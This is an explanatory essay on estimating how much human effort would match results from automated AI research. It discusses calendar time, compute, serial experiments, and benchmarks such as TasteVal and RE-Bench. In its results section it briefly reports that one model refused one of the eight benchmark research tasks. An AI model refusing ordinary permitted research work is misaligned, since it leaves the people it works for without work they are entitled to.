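# Could People Have Done It With More Time? Estimating the Human Effort Equivalent to Automated AI Research

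## What does "human-equivalent effort" mean?

Automated AI research is machine-learning research done by an automated research system, which is one or more AI agents that propose experiments, run them, read the results and choose the next ones. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same criterion, that the system, and no human, selects the next action. Some of these systems have beaten the human results they competed with. One example in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect for faster ways to train NanoGPT, a small language model. The company reports that its agents beat its human baseline.

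Human-equivalent effort is the human work that would have produced the same result from the same starting point, under stated limits on other resources. Most of the difficulty comes from having to judge what people would have done and to specify those limits.

Suppose agents spend 10,000 GPU-hours in one week trying to make a small language model train faster. (A GPU is the processor that does most machine-learning work, and 10,000 GPU-hours in a week means about sixty of them running day and night.) The agents cut the training time by 25%, while the best human result so far is a cut of 20%. These figures don't show whether people could have matched the agents with more time, because the 20% might come from one student with a few hundred GPU-hours or from ten specialists who had run out of ideas. Ding and colleagues also warn that a claim from such a system may rest on a weak baseline, or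 on a result picked afterwards from many attempts.

### The research loop and its inputs

Research of this kind proceeds in rounds, each of which consists of choosing experiments, running them, and reading the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark that makes these rounds easy to see by separating the design of experiments from their implementation. A "Researcher", either a human expert or the model being tested, writes a description of an experiment. A separate coding agent implements it on a single H100 (an Nvidia data-centre GPU) and sends back a report. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment, and this repeats until the budget runs out.

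Four inputs go into the loop. Experiment compute is the processor time the experiments use. Inference compute is the processor time the AI agents use while they plan experiments and read results. Labour is the time people spend working. Calendar time is the total time from start to finish, including nights and waiting. A person who starts a training run on Friday evening and reads the result on Monday has used almost no labour but nearly three days of calendar time.

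Published comparisons limit some of these inputs and leave others open. Jaffe and Sherburn allow 40 hours of GPU use and 120 hours of elapsed time, and a run ends when either runs out. They do not count the text that the Researcher model generates while thinking, so only the elapsed-time limit restricts its inference compute. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, notes that its widely used "time horizon" method, which grades tasks by how long they take people, does not fully specify budgets for experiment compute, calendar time or the number of scored attempts. METR thinks this matters little while agents stop making progress at spending levels far below those of humans, but it matters a good deal once agents keep improving as they spend more.

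The inputs also depend on one another. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) combine human labour, experiment compute and inference compute into a single quantity, research effort, and discuss how a shortage of any one can hold back the rest. For example, very capable agents are of limited use without processors to run their experiments. Calendar time enters their model differently, because they measure output as progress per unit of time. A research project with a deadline needs calendar time as a separate input, since the deadline limits how many rounds of experiments researchers can run and learn from.

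### Three questions about one result

Y_A(C, T) is the result the agents reach with experiment compute C in calendar time T, and Y_H(C, T) is the result a particular human team would reach with the same C and T. In the invented case, C is 10,000 GPU-hours, T is one week and Y_A(C, T) is a 25% cut. "Could people have done it?" splits into three questions that can have different answers.

- The same-deadline question: is Y_A(C, T) greater than Y_H(C, T)?
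- The human-equivalent time: what is the smallest T' at which Y_H(C, T') equals Y_A(C, T)?
- The reach question: does any such T' exist?

Suppose any of three teams might have taken on the problem with 10,000 GPU-hours. All the figures below are invented. Each cell represents a separate project that the team plans for that deadline from the start, with the full 10,000 GPU-hours available.

| Team | Given 1 week | Given 4 weeks | Given 10 weeks | Given 1 year | Human-equivalent time |
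|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow team | 18% | 22% | 25% | 27% | 10 weeks |
| Stuck team | 18% | 21% | 23% | 23%, and no more time helps | none |
| Fast team | 26% | 27% | 28% | 28% | under 1 week |

The agents beat the slow team 25% to 18% at the one-week deadline, but the team matches their result after ten weeks, so automation made the work ten times faster. The agents beat the stuck team by the same score at one week, but that team never catches up, however long it works. These two cases look the same in the first column. The fast team would have beaten the agents outright, and the old human record of 20% stood only because nobody had given such a team 10,000 GPU-hours.

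Automation can win the same-deadline comparison through speed alone, so only a "no" to the reach question shows that it achieved a result the team could not. Even then, the "no" holds only for that team with that much compute. The stuck team might reach 25% with 20,000 GPU-hours, or with one new member. The reach question is informative only if C is limited, because with unlimited compute and time, a team could try every variation it could think of, and a T' would exist for almost any result.

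Human-equivalent effort depends on the size of the team as well as the time it takes. If the slow team has five people who each work forty hours a week, ten weeks come to 2,000 hours of labour. A team of ten might need six weeks, which is less calendar time but more labour (2,400 hours). An estimate in either hours or weeks therefore has to include the team size.

Jaffe and Sherburn report two measures that roughly match this split. Their compute multiplier is the experiment compute the expert baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needs. Their performance multiplier compares final scores, regardless of how quickly each side reached them. In their worked illustration, a model matches the expert's final score after 20 GPU-hours, while the expert took 40, and finishes with 1.5 times the expert's score. The compute multiplier is therefore 2 and the performance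 multiplier is 1.5. Neither number shows whether the expert would also have reached the model's final score with another month, which is a question of reach.

The answers can also change with the budget. METR describes agents as doing better than people at low budgets and worse at high ones. Its "expenditure horizon" is the amount of money at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. METR expects that eventually there will be no such point, because people will no longer overtake agents at any budget.

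Y_A and Y_H both depend partly on luck. Each is a spread of possible results, and a single run is one draw from it. When METR re-ran the solutions its agents had found for speeding up NanoGPT training, the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, vanished, so there was no achievement for which to estimate the equivalent human effort.

### What else to hold fixed

Y_H is undefined until we specify which humans it refers to. TasteVal's expert baseline is the best of at least two attempts on each task, from a pool of 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. The same models would have had higher multipliers against a baseline of graduate students who started without preparation.

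The starting point matters as much as the choice of people. METR wants the people and the agent to start from a state that earlier agents have not worked on, since the gains that are easy for an agent may already be gone. It also wants the agent to have no knowledge of later work. In some early runs, METR started models from a NanoGPT record of November 2024, and one of them, Opus 4.7, wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" that people had published later, which means such a run measures memory as well as research.

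Human teams raise the same problem, and it is harder to police. If a team gets a year instead of a week, the rest of the field keeps publishing during that year. If the team is allowed to read new papers, its T' may be short because somebody else solved the research problem. In the extreme case, the team reads the agents' own write-up and matches the result in an afternoon. If the team isn't allowed to read anything new, the comparison is cleaner, but hardly anyone does research in such isolation. Either rule is defensible, as long as whoever reports T' also reports the rule.

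Human-equivalent effort also depends on which AI tools the humans can use. Jaffe and Sherburn barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, but the experts, like the models, had an AI agent write and run all the code. Y_H in TasteVal therefore reflects human judgement with AI execution. That suits a benchmark of research taste, which is skill at choosing problems and experiments and at drawing conclusions from results. It would be the wrong Y_H for estimating what a team would have done without any AI or with every current tool.

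The least obvious condition is how to count the compute that ran the agents. Suppose that in the invented case the agents used 4,000 GPU-hours for their own planning and reading, on top of the 10,000 for experiments. A human team thinks without GPUs, so it could be given either 10,000 or 14,000 GPU-hours for experiments. For comparing skill at choosing experiments, 10,000 is right. A laboratory manager with 14,000 GPU-hours to allocate should instead compare the agents with Y_H(14,000, T). The difference may be small where experiments make up most of the cost. They accounted for roughly 70 to 90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs, though METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully. For whole laboratories, it is unknown how much compute would move from running agents to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on inference compute's share of research spending, but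 they cite a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

### The outcome nobody observes

With every condition fixed, Y_H(C, T) is a definite quantity, but it is unobserved for a project that agents have already carried out. The same problem arises in medicine. In an example from the textbook section *Problem of causal inference*, a patient named Joyce gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. With the new surgery she would have died after one, but we can't learn that by observing her on the standard treatment. We see at most one of the two outcomes, with the treatment or without it, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference. According to *Causality*, the opening chapter of Imbens and Rubin's textbook, the unit being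 treated can also be a firm or a collection of people, so it can be a research project.

Running the project again without the agents would not show how long people would have needed, because they now know the answer. Asking them to estimate the time is easy but unreliable. METR (2026), reporting a survey on AI use, advises scepticism about answers to counterfactual questions like this. Its own staff gave lower estimates of AI's benefit than any other group it looked at, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind earlier findings of a gap between how much AI seems to help and how much it actually does.

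The remaining option is to observe other people doing the work. The course notes *ITE* quote Imbens and Rubin's suggestion to observe different objects at approximately the same time instead of one object repeatedly, and add that any such comparison rests on assumptions. In research, this means using a human-only arm, a group of people who work on the same problem without the automated system. Their result stands in for the missing Y_H, on the assumption that they resemble the team that would otherwise have done the work. Randomly assigning people or problems makes that assumption more plausible.

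A human-only arm with a one-week deadline yields Y_H for one week, which is enough to answer the same-deadline question. Finding the human-equivalent time, T', requires the people to keep working until they catch up. If they haven't caught up after a year, the trial shows only that T' is longer than a year. No finite trial can show that T' does not exist, so a "no" to the reach question will always depend on an argument that the team's progress was flattening out. Human trials are also expensive. An expert attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, including salary, compared with $282 for a run by the best model, and the expert attempts lasted five days at most.

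### Why forecasters care

Gains in speed, cost and reach have different consequences for how fast AI will improve. In the slow team example, the agents did in one week what the people would do in ten, but they also used ten weeks' worth of the people's compute. A laboratory with a supply of 1,000 GPU-hours a week cannot sustain that pace. Its people already get to 25% in ten weeks on that supply, and agents on the same supply might do no better. A gain in cost frees money for more projects, which helps if there are more projects worth doing and processors to run them on. A gain in reach matters most over the long run because it raises the level at which progress would stall. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, bases an argument about automation on imagined companies with equal total compute but very unequal time and staff.

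The forecasting models are sensitive to these distinctions. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without outside growth in staff or compute. In their calibration, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability, to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%. Treating the tenfold speed gain above as a tenfold productivity gain would make the 9% estimate far too high.

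Good data for such models are scarce. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Jaffe and Sherburn offer one of the few direct measurements. They find that the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. In what they call a naive extrapolation, they put the faster-growing compute multiplier into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model, and the median date for AI that far surpasses people moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

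## Why does calendar time matter when compute is equal?

In the invented example, the slow team went from 18% to 25% when it had ten weeks instead of one, on the same compute. The nine extra weeks gave the team more chances to look at results and change its plans before using the rest of the compute, though they didn't allow any extra experiments.

### Fifteen tests on three schedules

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's parameters. Suppose a training run works at low learning rates and crashes above some critical value. A researcher wants to locate that value and has enough compute for fifteen test runs. Each run shows, without noise, whether the critical value is above or below the learning rate tested.

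If all fifteen runs start at once, they divide the range into 16 intervals, and the results show which one contains the critical value. If the researcher does three rounds of five, each round divides the remaining interval into six, so the fifteen runs can distinguish 6^3 = 216 intervals. If the researcher does one run at a time, each run halves the remaining interval, and together they can distinguish 2^15 = 32,768 intervals. In general, n rounds of m runs can distinguish (m + 1)^n intervals.

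All three schedules use enough compute for fifteen runs. The researcher would need 32,767 runs to separate 32,768 cases in a single round, so more hardware is a very poor substitute for more rounds on this problem.

A threshold search is close to the best case for serial experiments, and a fixed sweep is at the other extreme. Suppose a researcher has to test every combination of three batch sizes and five learning rates. No result changes what to run next, so running the fifteen experiments one at a time produces the same results as running them all at once. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) makes the same point about prototype testing. If engineers learn nothing between tests, running them in sequence has no advantage, apart from practical constraints such as scarce equipment.

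Many problems fall between the two. Suppose there are fifteen equally promising ideas, exactly one of them works, and a failed test rules out only the idea tested. Testing them one at a time takes eight tests on average, compared with fifteen for testing them all at once. That saves nearly half the compute, but it doesn't find anything the batch would have missed. The value of an extra round therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from one result about experiments they haven't run yet.

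With the same number of experiments and no deadline, a serial schedule is in principle never worse than a batch schedule, because a researcher can always run the batch's experiments one by one and ignore the results until the end. In practice, agents and people may not use the extra rounds well.

### How many rounds are enough?

Economists and statisticians studied this trade-off long before AI agents existed. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considered a problem with ten possible approaches, each of which costs the same, takes one period and has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 89% whether the team tries them all at once or in stages. Working in stages lowers the expected cost, because the team can stop when an approach succeeds.

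If a team spreads A approaches evenly over k periods, and each fails with probability q, Scherer's formula for the expected cost, in units of one approach, is

(A/k) × (1 + q^(A/k) + q^(2A/k) + …), with k terms in the sum.

For his ten approaches, this comes to 10 units if everything runs at once, 6.6 over two periods, 5.0 over five and 4.5 over ten. Going from one period to two saves 3.4 units, while going from five to ten saves only half a unit. For a team in a hurry, each further cut in the schedule adds more units than the last.

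Compressing a project's schedule raises its cost more when the project needs a higher chance of success. Scherer found that when each approach has about a 5% chance of working, a project planned for a 99% chance of overall success costs about 4.3 times as much in one period as in 25. For a project planned for a 50% chance, the ratio is 1.4. Learning between trials strengthens the case for a longer schedule, because trials that all run in the first period can't build on each other's results.

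Much of this saving comes from stopping early, though, and machine-learning projects often have no natural stopping point. A team trying to speed up training will usually keep going after its first success. Scherer acknowledges that if the quality of solutions varies, running many approaches at once has the benefit of producing more successes to choose from.

Research on "bandit" problems, named after slot machines with unknown payouts, gives a more precise account of how quickly the benefit of extra rounds runs out. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) uses a setup motivated by clinical trials. Doctors choose between two treatments for N patients, whom they treat in M batches, and can change course only between batches. Regret is the total benefit that patients miss by getting the worse treatment. The best policy in the paper keeps worst-case regret to the order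 of N^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), up to logarithmic factors.

With a million patients, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that formula gives about 10,000 for two batches, 2,700 for three and 1,600 for four. Adjusting after every patient would reduce it to about 1,000, so four batches capture most of the available benefit. The number of batches needed for the best worst-case rate grows extremely slowly, as log log N. Doctors need more batches, on the order of log N, to match the lower regret possible when one treatment is clearly better. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends both results to any number of treatments.

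This looks very different from the threshold search, where every extra round multiplied the number of cases. Here the two treatments are known from the start and individual outcomes are noisy, so most of the work is repeating the same measurement, which doctors can do in parallel. In the threshold search, each result determines which test is worth running. Research resembles the threshold search whenever a result points to an experiment that nobody had considered. The bandit figures also don't transfer directly to research, because regret is summed over every patient along the way, while a research team mostly cares about its best result at the end.

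Loch and colleagues add a price for waiting. In their model, one of K candidate designs is right, each test costs c, and each round of waiting costs w. The best number of batches is

b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2cK/w), rounded down,

and since the last batch in their count is empty, the actual number of rounds is b − 1. (The formula applies between two limits: very cheap tests should all run at once, and very expensive ones should run singly.) Take 100 equally likely candidates, $10 for a test and $100 for a round of waiting. The formula gives four rounds, of 40, 30, 20 and 10 tests, with an expected total cost of $850. Testing everything at once would cost $1,100, and testing one at a time would cost $5,555 on average.

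If a round of waiting costs $10 instead of $100, the best number of rounds rises to thirteen. Quicker feedback makes it worthwhile to learn between tests, a regime Loch and colleagues call "fast-sequential." They also conclude that noisy tests make parallel schedules less attractive. An AI agent that reads results in minutes shortens each round, so a laboratory using agents should split the same experiments into more rounds than it would with people. People working to the same deadline have to run larger batches and learn less from them.

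### Reading time and experiment time

If an experiment lasts d hours, and reading the result and deciding what to do next takes r hours of calendar time (not labour), then n rounds take n(d + r) hours. A team that completes three rounds of one-hour experiments every 24 hours has an average r of 7, while an agent that needs six minutes between experiments has an r of 0.1.

The table compares them over 100 rounds of one experiment each, so both use identical compute.

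| Length of one experiment | Agent | Team | Team's time divided by agent's | Rounds the team has finished when the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 110 hours | 800 hours | 7.3 | 13 |
| 24 hours | 2,410 hours | 3,100 hours | 1.3 | 77 |

The agent's speed advantage shrinks from more than sevenfold to about 30%, although it reads just as fast as before. As d grows, the ratio (d + 7)/(d + 0.1) approaches 1.

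In the threshold search, a team with one-hour experiments and a 110-hour deadline has time for thirteen rounds. It can still use all its compute by running seven or eight tests per round, but this narrows the range about as much as 40 successive halvings, compared with the agent's 100. With day-long experiments and a 2,410-hour deadline, the team has time for 77 rounds, which narrow the range about as much as 90 halvings. To match the agent's 100, the team would need 800 hours in the first case and 3,100 in the second.

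More calendar time can cancel an advantage that comes only from reading speed. If the agent is still ahead after both sides have completed 100 rounds on the same compute, and luck and coding errors don't explain the gap, the agent must have chosen better experiments.

Real agents don't have a fixed r either. In a run reported in March 2026 by SkyPilot, an open-source project for launching computing jobs, the agent needed about one minute of setup and thinking for every five minutes of training. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), where an agent improved software for simulated social dilemmas, the agent's reading, editing and planning took 41% of elapsed time, or 25.6 of 62.2 hours. Thinking was a large part of each round there because the experiments were short. The same amount of thinking would be a very small part of each round if the experiments lasted a day.

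Agents can also think while experiments run. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs training jobs in the background and sends the agent each result as soon as it is ready, so the agent can keep several experiments going. This partly parallel schedule keeps the GPUs busy, but the agent learns somewhat less because it picks its next experiment before seeing the results of those still running.

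For people, r depends a lot on when an experiment finishes. A 16-hour run started at 5 p.m. finishes at 9 the next morning, so the night adds no delay. Seven hours is probably too pessimistic for a team that can time its day-long runs to end during working hours. If so, the agent's advantage on long experiments would be even smaller.

### Agents with one GPU and with many

Several groups have tried giving agents more hardware, often using Andrej Karpathy's small project autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy designed it for one agent following a single path and wants the next version to have many agents exploring in parallel.

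SkyPilot gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 16 GPUs for about eight hours. The agent submitted around 910 experiments, about 700 of which gave valid results, and reduced the model's error from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte, a 2.87% improvement. SkyPilot says one GPU would have taken about 72 hours, nine times as long.

However, SkyPilot only simulated the one-GPU agent's 72 hours. At ten experiments an hour, that comes to 720 experiments, almost the same as the number of valid results from the 16 GPUs, so the simulation seems to assume that an agent working serially would need as many experiments. But a one-GPU agent would have had some 700 chances to change direction, while the agent with 16 GPUs had about 80, if each wave took six minutes. The simulation can't show whether those extra chances would have reduced the number of experiments the agent needed. Even under the simulation's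 assumptions, the parallel run used 128 GPU-hours to do what one GPU would have done in 72, because 16 GPUs delivered only nine times the throughput.

SkyPilot thinks that running in parallel improved the search. In one wave, the agent tried six model widths, saw a trend and moved to the best one. SkyPilot argues that a serial agent might have tried a single new width, seen no improvement and dropped the idea. This plausibly describes how current agents behave, but a serial agent could have run the same six widths one after another, in about half an hour, before deciding. The weakness is the greedy habit of judging each change on its own.

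Belio (2026), in *Autonomous ML research loop with Red Hat OpenShift AI*, ran an autoresearch agent unattended for 24 hours. It completed 198 experiments, about one every seven minutes, and improved validation loss by 2.3%. SkyPilot's agent improved its own score by 2.2% in about 200 experiments, which took roughly two hours. The set-ups differ, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that early gains depend more on the number of experiments than on the number of rounds. SkyPilot's agent gained only another 0.7 percentage points from the next 500 experiments and almost nothing from the last 200.

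Experiments are even scarcer on heavier tasks. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) estimate that an agent that has one GPU and waits for each result can evaluate about 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day on the most demanding of a set of machine-learning competitions. Their system uses eight GPUs and runs about eight times as many experiments. Its average percentile rank against human competitors was 81.5% after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. The 1.6-point gain came with three times the calendar time and three times the compute, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

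*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares one long attempt at a task with several shorter, independent attempts that use the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget helped only when each attempt was still long enough to make progress, and newer models generally gained less from splitting. This fits the idea that better models get more out of reading their own earlier results. However, the study used benchmark tasks, not research projects.

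*CHART* (2026) found the opposite for web searches. Two versions of a model learned to answer questions with about 25 searches each. The version that issued several searches per turn answered 4 percentage points more questions correctly than the version that issued one, and took 4.4 times fewer turns. It also processed much less text, because an agent rereads its growing transcript every turn. The contrast may arise because web searches depend less on one another than experiments do, but *CHART* does not test that explanation.

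Parallel agents also need some way to learn from each other. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 independent agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. Between the tenth and the twentieth agent, each agent added to a team raised the score about twice as much as each added independent agent.

Coordination can also go wrong. *ResearchGym* (2026) let agents launch several training runs at once, and they spent their time debugging the coordination instead of exploring more ideas. One agent started three jobs, got only empty logs, and scored zero. But in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which used one GPU and equal budgets, a single agent working on one path made moderate gains early and then quickly plateaued, while teams of agents improved more slowly at first.

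### Would people use the extra time well?

The 800-hour figure assumes that the team's hundredth round is as good as the agent's. There are several reasons to doubt this, and one reason to think people might need fewer than 100 rounds.

People can read only a limited number of results. One hundred over 800 hours is manageable, but if each of SkyPilot's 910 experiments took a person ten minutes to read, the total would be about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Several people could share the reading, but then nobody would see all the results, and they could easily miss a pattern that spans two people's experiments. For searches with thousands of small experiments, r grows with the number of results in each round, and extra calendar time helps less than the formula implies.

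People also forget things over 3,100 hours, which is more than four months. Agents have a similar problem because a long search produces more text than a model can hold in a single session. Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by storing every request, result and note in a shared record outside the agents. A human team can keep such a record too, but it would have to be disciplined about writing things down.

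Problems with dividing the work are harder to fix. Scherer warned that when one organisation pursues several approaches at once, they all tend to stay close to the ideas its leaders favour, citing the US Air Force's early emphasis on heat-sink re-entry techniques. Adding researchers to a laboratory also brings diminishing returns. Copies of a single model may be even more alike than colleagues. Zhou and colleagues ran four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 for 104 hours, with eight GPUs each, and all four built on the same public dataset within the first hour and tested few alternatives afterwards. A human team with varied backgrounds might do better, but only if its members are free to disagree about what to try.

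Calendar time also matters because idle hardware can cost money. With one-hour experiments, the team's GPU runs for one hour in every eight, while the agent's is busy about 91% of the time. The two use the same compute if the budget counts only the hours when the GPU is running, as Jaffe and Sherburn's does. But if the team rents its GPU around the clock at SkyPilot's price of about $2 an hour, it pays $1,600, while the agent's operator pays $220. That difference is trivial next to salaries. For an experiment that needs a thousand GPUs, the costs rise to $1.6 million and $220,000, and a laboratory would want another project ready to use the machines in between.

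The field keeps advancing while a team works, so the team's result may be worth less when it arrives, even if the team avoids reading new papers. A method that saves 10% of training costs can't save anything on the models a company trained while waiting for it. Scherer likewise concludes that teams should plan to run more approaches at once when having a solution brings a greater benefit per period. Delay can reduce the value of a result without changing whether the team could have achieved it.

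However, people can think while they wait, and a well-chosen experiment can replace several mediocre ones. According to the rounds formula, with day-long experiments, a team that needs only 77 rounds finishes slightly before an agent that needs 100, and uses 23% less compute. With one-hour experiments, the team would need to finish in 13 rounds to keep up with the agent, which seems hard to achieve through good judgement.

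Easy access to hardware may also discourage agents from thinking. METR gave its agents continuous access to four H100 nodes in the NanoGPT runs and believes this is why they ran so many experiments. But agents can spend longer on each decision too. A later version of SkyPilot's system has the agent read papers and study other projects' attempts before it runs anything. When each experiment takes a day, letting an agent think for an hour per round instead of six minutes extends 100 rounds from 2,410 hours to 2,500, an increase of less than 4%. Careful thought therefore adds little to the total time for either people or agents when experiments are long, and the number of rounds each needs has to be measured. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark measures this with one experiment at a time, so neither can make up for poor choices by running more experiments at once.

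## What happens when people and agents get the same budgets?

In two benchmarks, people and agents worked on the same machine-learning problems with the same budgets. People overtook the agents as the budget grew in the older benchmark, but in the newer one the best model was ahead when the budget ran out, and people showed no sign of catching up.

The older benchmark, *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates from 2024, so its scores are for models that are now several generations old. It collected 71 attempts by 61 human experts at seven research-engineering problems, with eight hours for each attempt. The experts scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the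 best agent with a total of 32 hours.

Wijk and colleagues used a "best-of-k" method, which takes k separate attempts, keeps the best score and adds up the hours. The people's 32-hour total combined four separate eight-hour attempts, so no expert worked on a problem for 32 hours. A person's eight hours were one continuous piece of work, while an agent's eight hours could be several shorter attempts that each started from scratch. These figures therefore don't form one returns curve, meaning the result reached as a function of what each side has spent.

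Repeated attempts raise the best score even if nobody gets better at the problem. If every expert attempt had the same independent 24% chance of matching the reference solution, the best of four would match it about 67% of the time (1 − 0.76^4). The people's lead at 32 hours therefore comes partly from variety among experts, which copies of a single model may lack. The lead is weak evidence about what one expert would do with four times as long to work. RE-Bench measured Y_H, the human result, only up to eight hours.

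### Forty GPU-hours each

TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave each side one continuous attempt with a much larger budget of 40 GPU-hours. Each side ran one experiment at a time and had a limit of 120 hours.

The eight tasks include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences and defending models against adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions don't leak into future models' training, which also prevents outsiders from checking them. They published one unused task as an example. In it, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million. A fixed script then trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average error across the nine languages, weighted equally.

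The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but 12 million of Zulu. In a sample exchange, the Researcher starts by giving each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which means going through the Zulu text between four and five times. The report on that experiment gives the error for each language. The Researcher then has to decide whether to filter out junk pages, change the shares, or do something else, which is the kind of judgement TasteVal is meant to measure.

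Anthropic's Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code for everyone, without knowing whether a person or a model had designed the experiment. One monitoring model rejected any description that left research decisions to the coding agent, and another rejected reports that contained advice. Without these checks, the coding agent could have made up for a weak Researcher's poor judgement. Researchers saw their scores on one set of data, but their final result came from a hidden test set, so they gained little by fitting quirks of the visible data.

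The 120-hour limit hardly mattered, since no expert reached it and only 1.3% of model runs did. The median model run took 48 hours, while the median expert worked for 67. How many calendar days the experts took is less clear. If the limit meant five consecutive days, the median expert would have worked more than 13 hours a day, so the clock may have counted only working time. In that case, the attempts lasted longer than five days, and the experts could also think about the problem during their nights off.

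### A worked compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn rescale the scores on each task so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert's final result gets 1. The scores below are invented and show one expert and two models on a single task.

| GPU-hours spent | 10 | 16 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Leading model | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
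| Trailing model | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The compute multiplier compares how many GPU-hours two runs took to reach the lower of their final scores. The leading model reached the expert's final score of 1.00 after 16 GPU-hours, and the expert took 40, so the model's multiplier is 40/16 = 2.5. The trailing model took 40 GPU-hours to reach its final score of 0.84, and the expert took 16, so the model's multiplier is 16/40 = 0.4. The performance multipliers are the models' final scores, 1.14 and 0.84.

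Nothing the leading model did after hour 16 affects this comparison, so its compute multiplier would still be 2.5 if it had finished at 3.00 instead of 1.14.

The formula also counts the weaker run's whole budget, even if that run stopped improving early. Suppose the expert had reached 1.00 after 25 hours and then spent 15 hours on ideas that failed. The multiplier would still be 40/16, or 2.5, although using the 25 hours the expert needed to reach that score would give 25/16, or about 1.6. Counting the whole budget is reasonable if the expert had to use all of it and was trying to improve throughout. But it means that a multiplier of 2.5 doesn't always show that the model reached the same score 2.5 times as fast.

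### The results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, usually running each one six times per task, and averaged the results. The table shows a selection, with 95% intervals in brackets. Anthropic makes the Opus and Fable models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Opus 5.0, forced to think longer | 2.11 (1.47–2.96) | 1.29 (1.08–1.61) |
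| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Only the first two rows have intervals entirely above 1. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but this made little difference, since scoring everyone on the other seven gives it 2.25. The intervals are wide mainly because the multipliers differ so much between tasks, often by orders of magnitude. A model can average 2.30 while being far ahead on some tasks and behind on others.

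Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient as the experts, but its final scores were only 14% higher. Returns curves flatten, so late in a run even a small improvement in score takes a lot of compute. A large lead in efficiency therefore produces only a small lead in score. The leading model in the invented example has similar figures.

The compute multiplier has recently doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), while the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8). Flattening may also explain much of this gap. Before December 2025, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months. The performance multiplier has shown no significant change of pace.

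Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose from 0.37 to 1.14 while the compute multiplier doubled a little over four times, or once for each 0.18 increase in the performance multiplier. If that ratio held at every level and the performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months, the compute multiplier would double about every 15 months when the performance multiplier was 0.25, and about every four months when it was 1. These doubling times are close to those Jaffe and Sherburn found before and after the break. The calculation is rough, and the ratio surely varies between tasks, but it suggests that the recent acceleration could come from models reaching the flat part of the curve, without any change in how fast their final results improve.

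The first public replies to TasteVal were mostly about the three-month figure. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited the benchmark as one reason he now expects self-improving AI in 2027 instead of 2028. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), a Brazilian press report, was more careful, explaining that the figure concerns compute efficiency on these tasks and that final scores had not accelerated in the same way. Neither adds evidence about what people would do with a longer budget.

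### Beyond the end of the human curve

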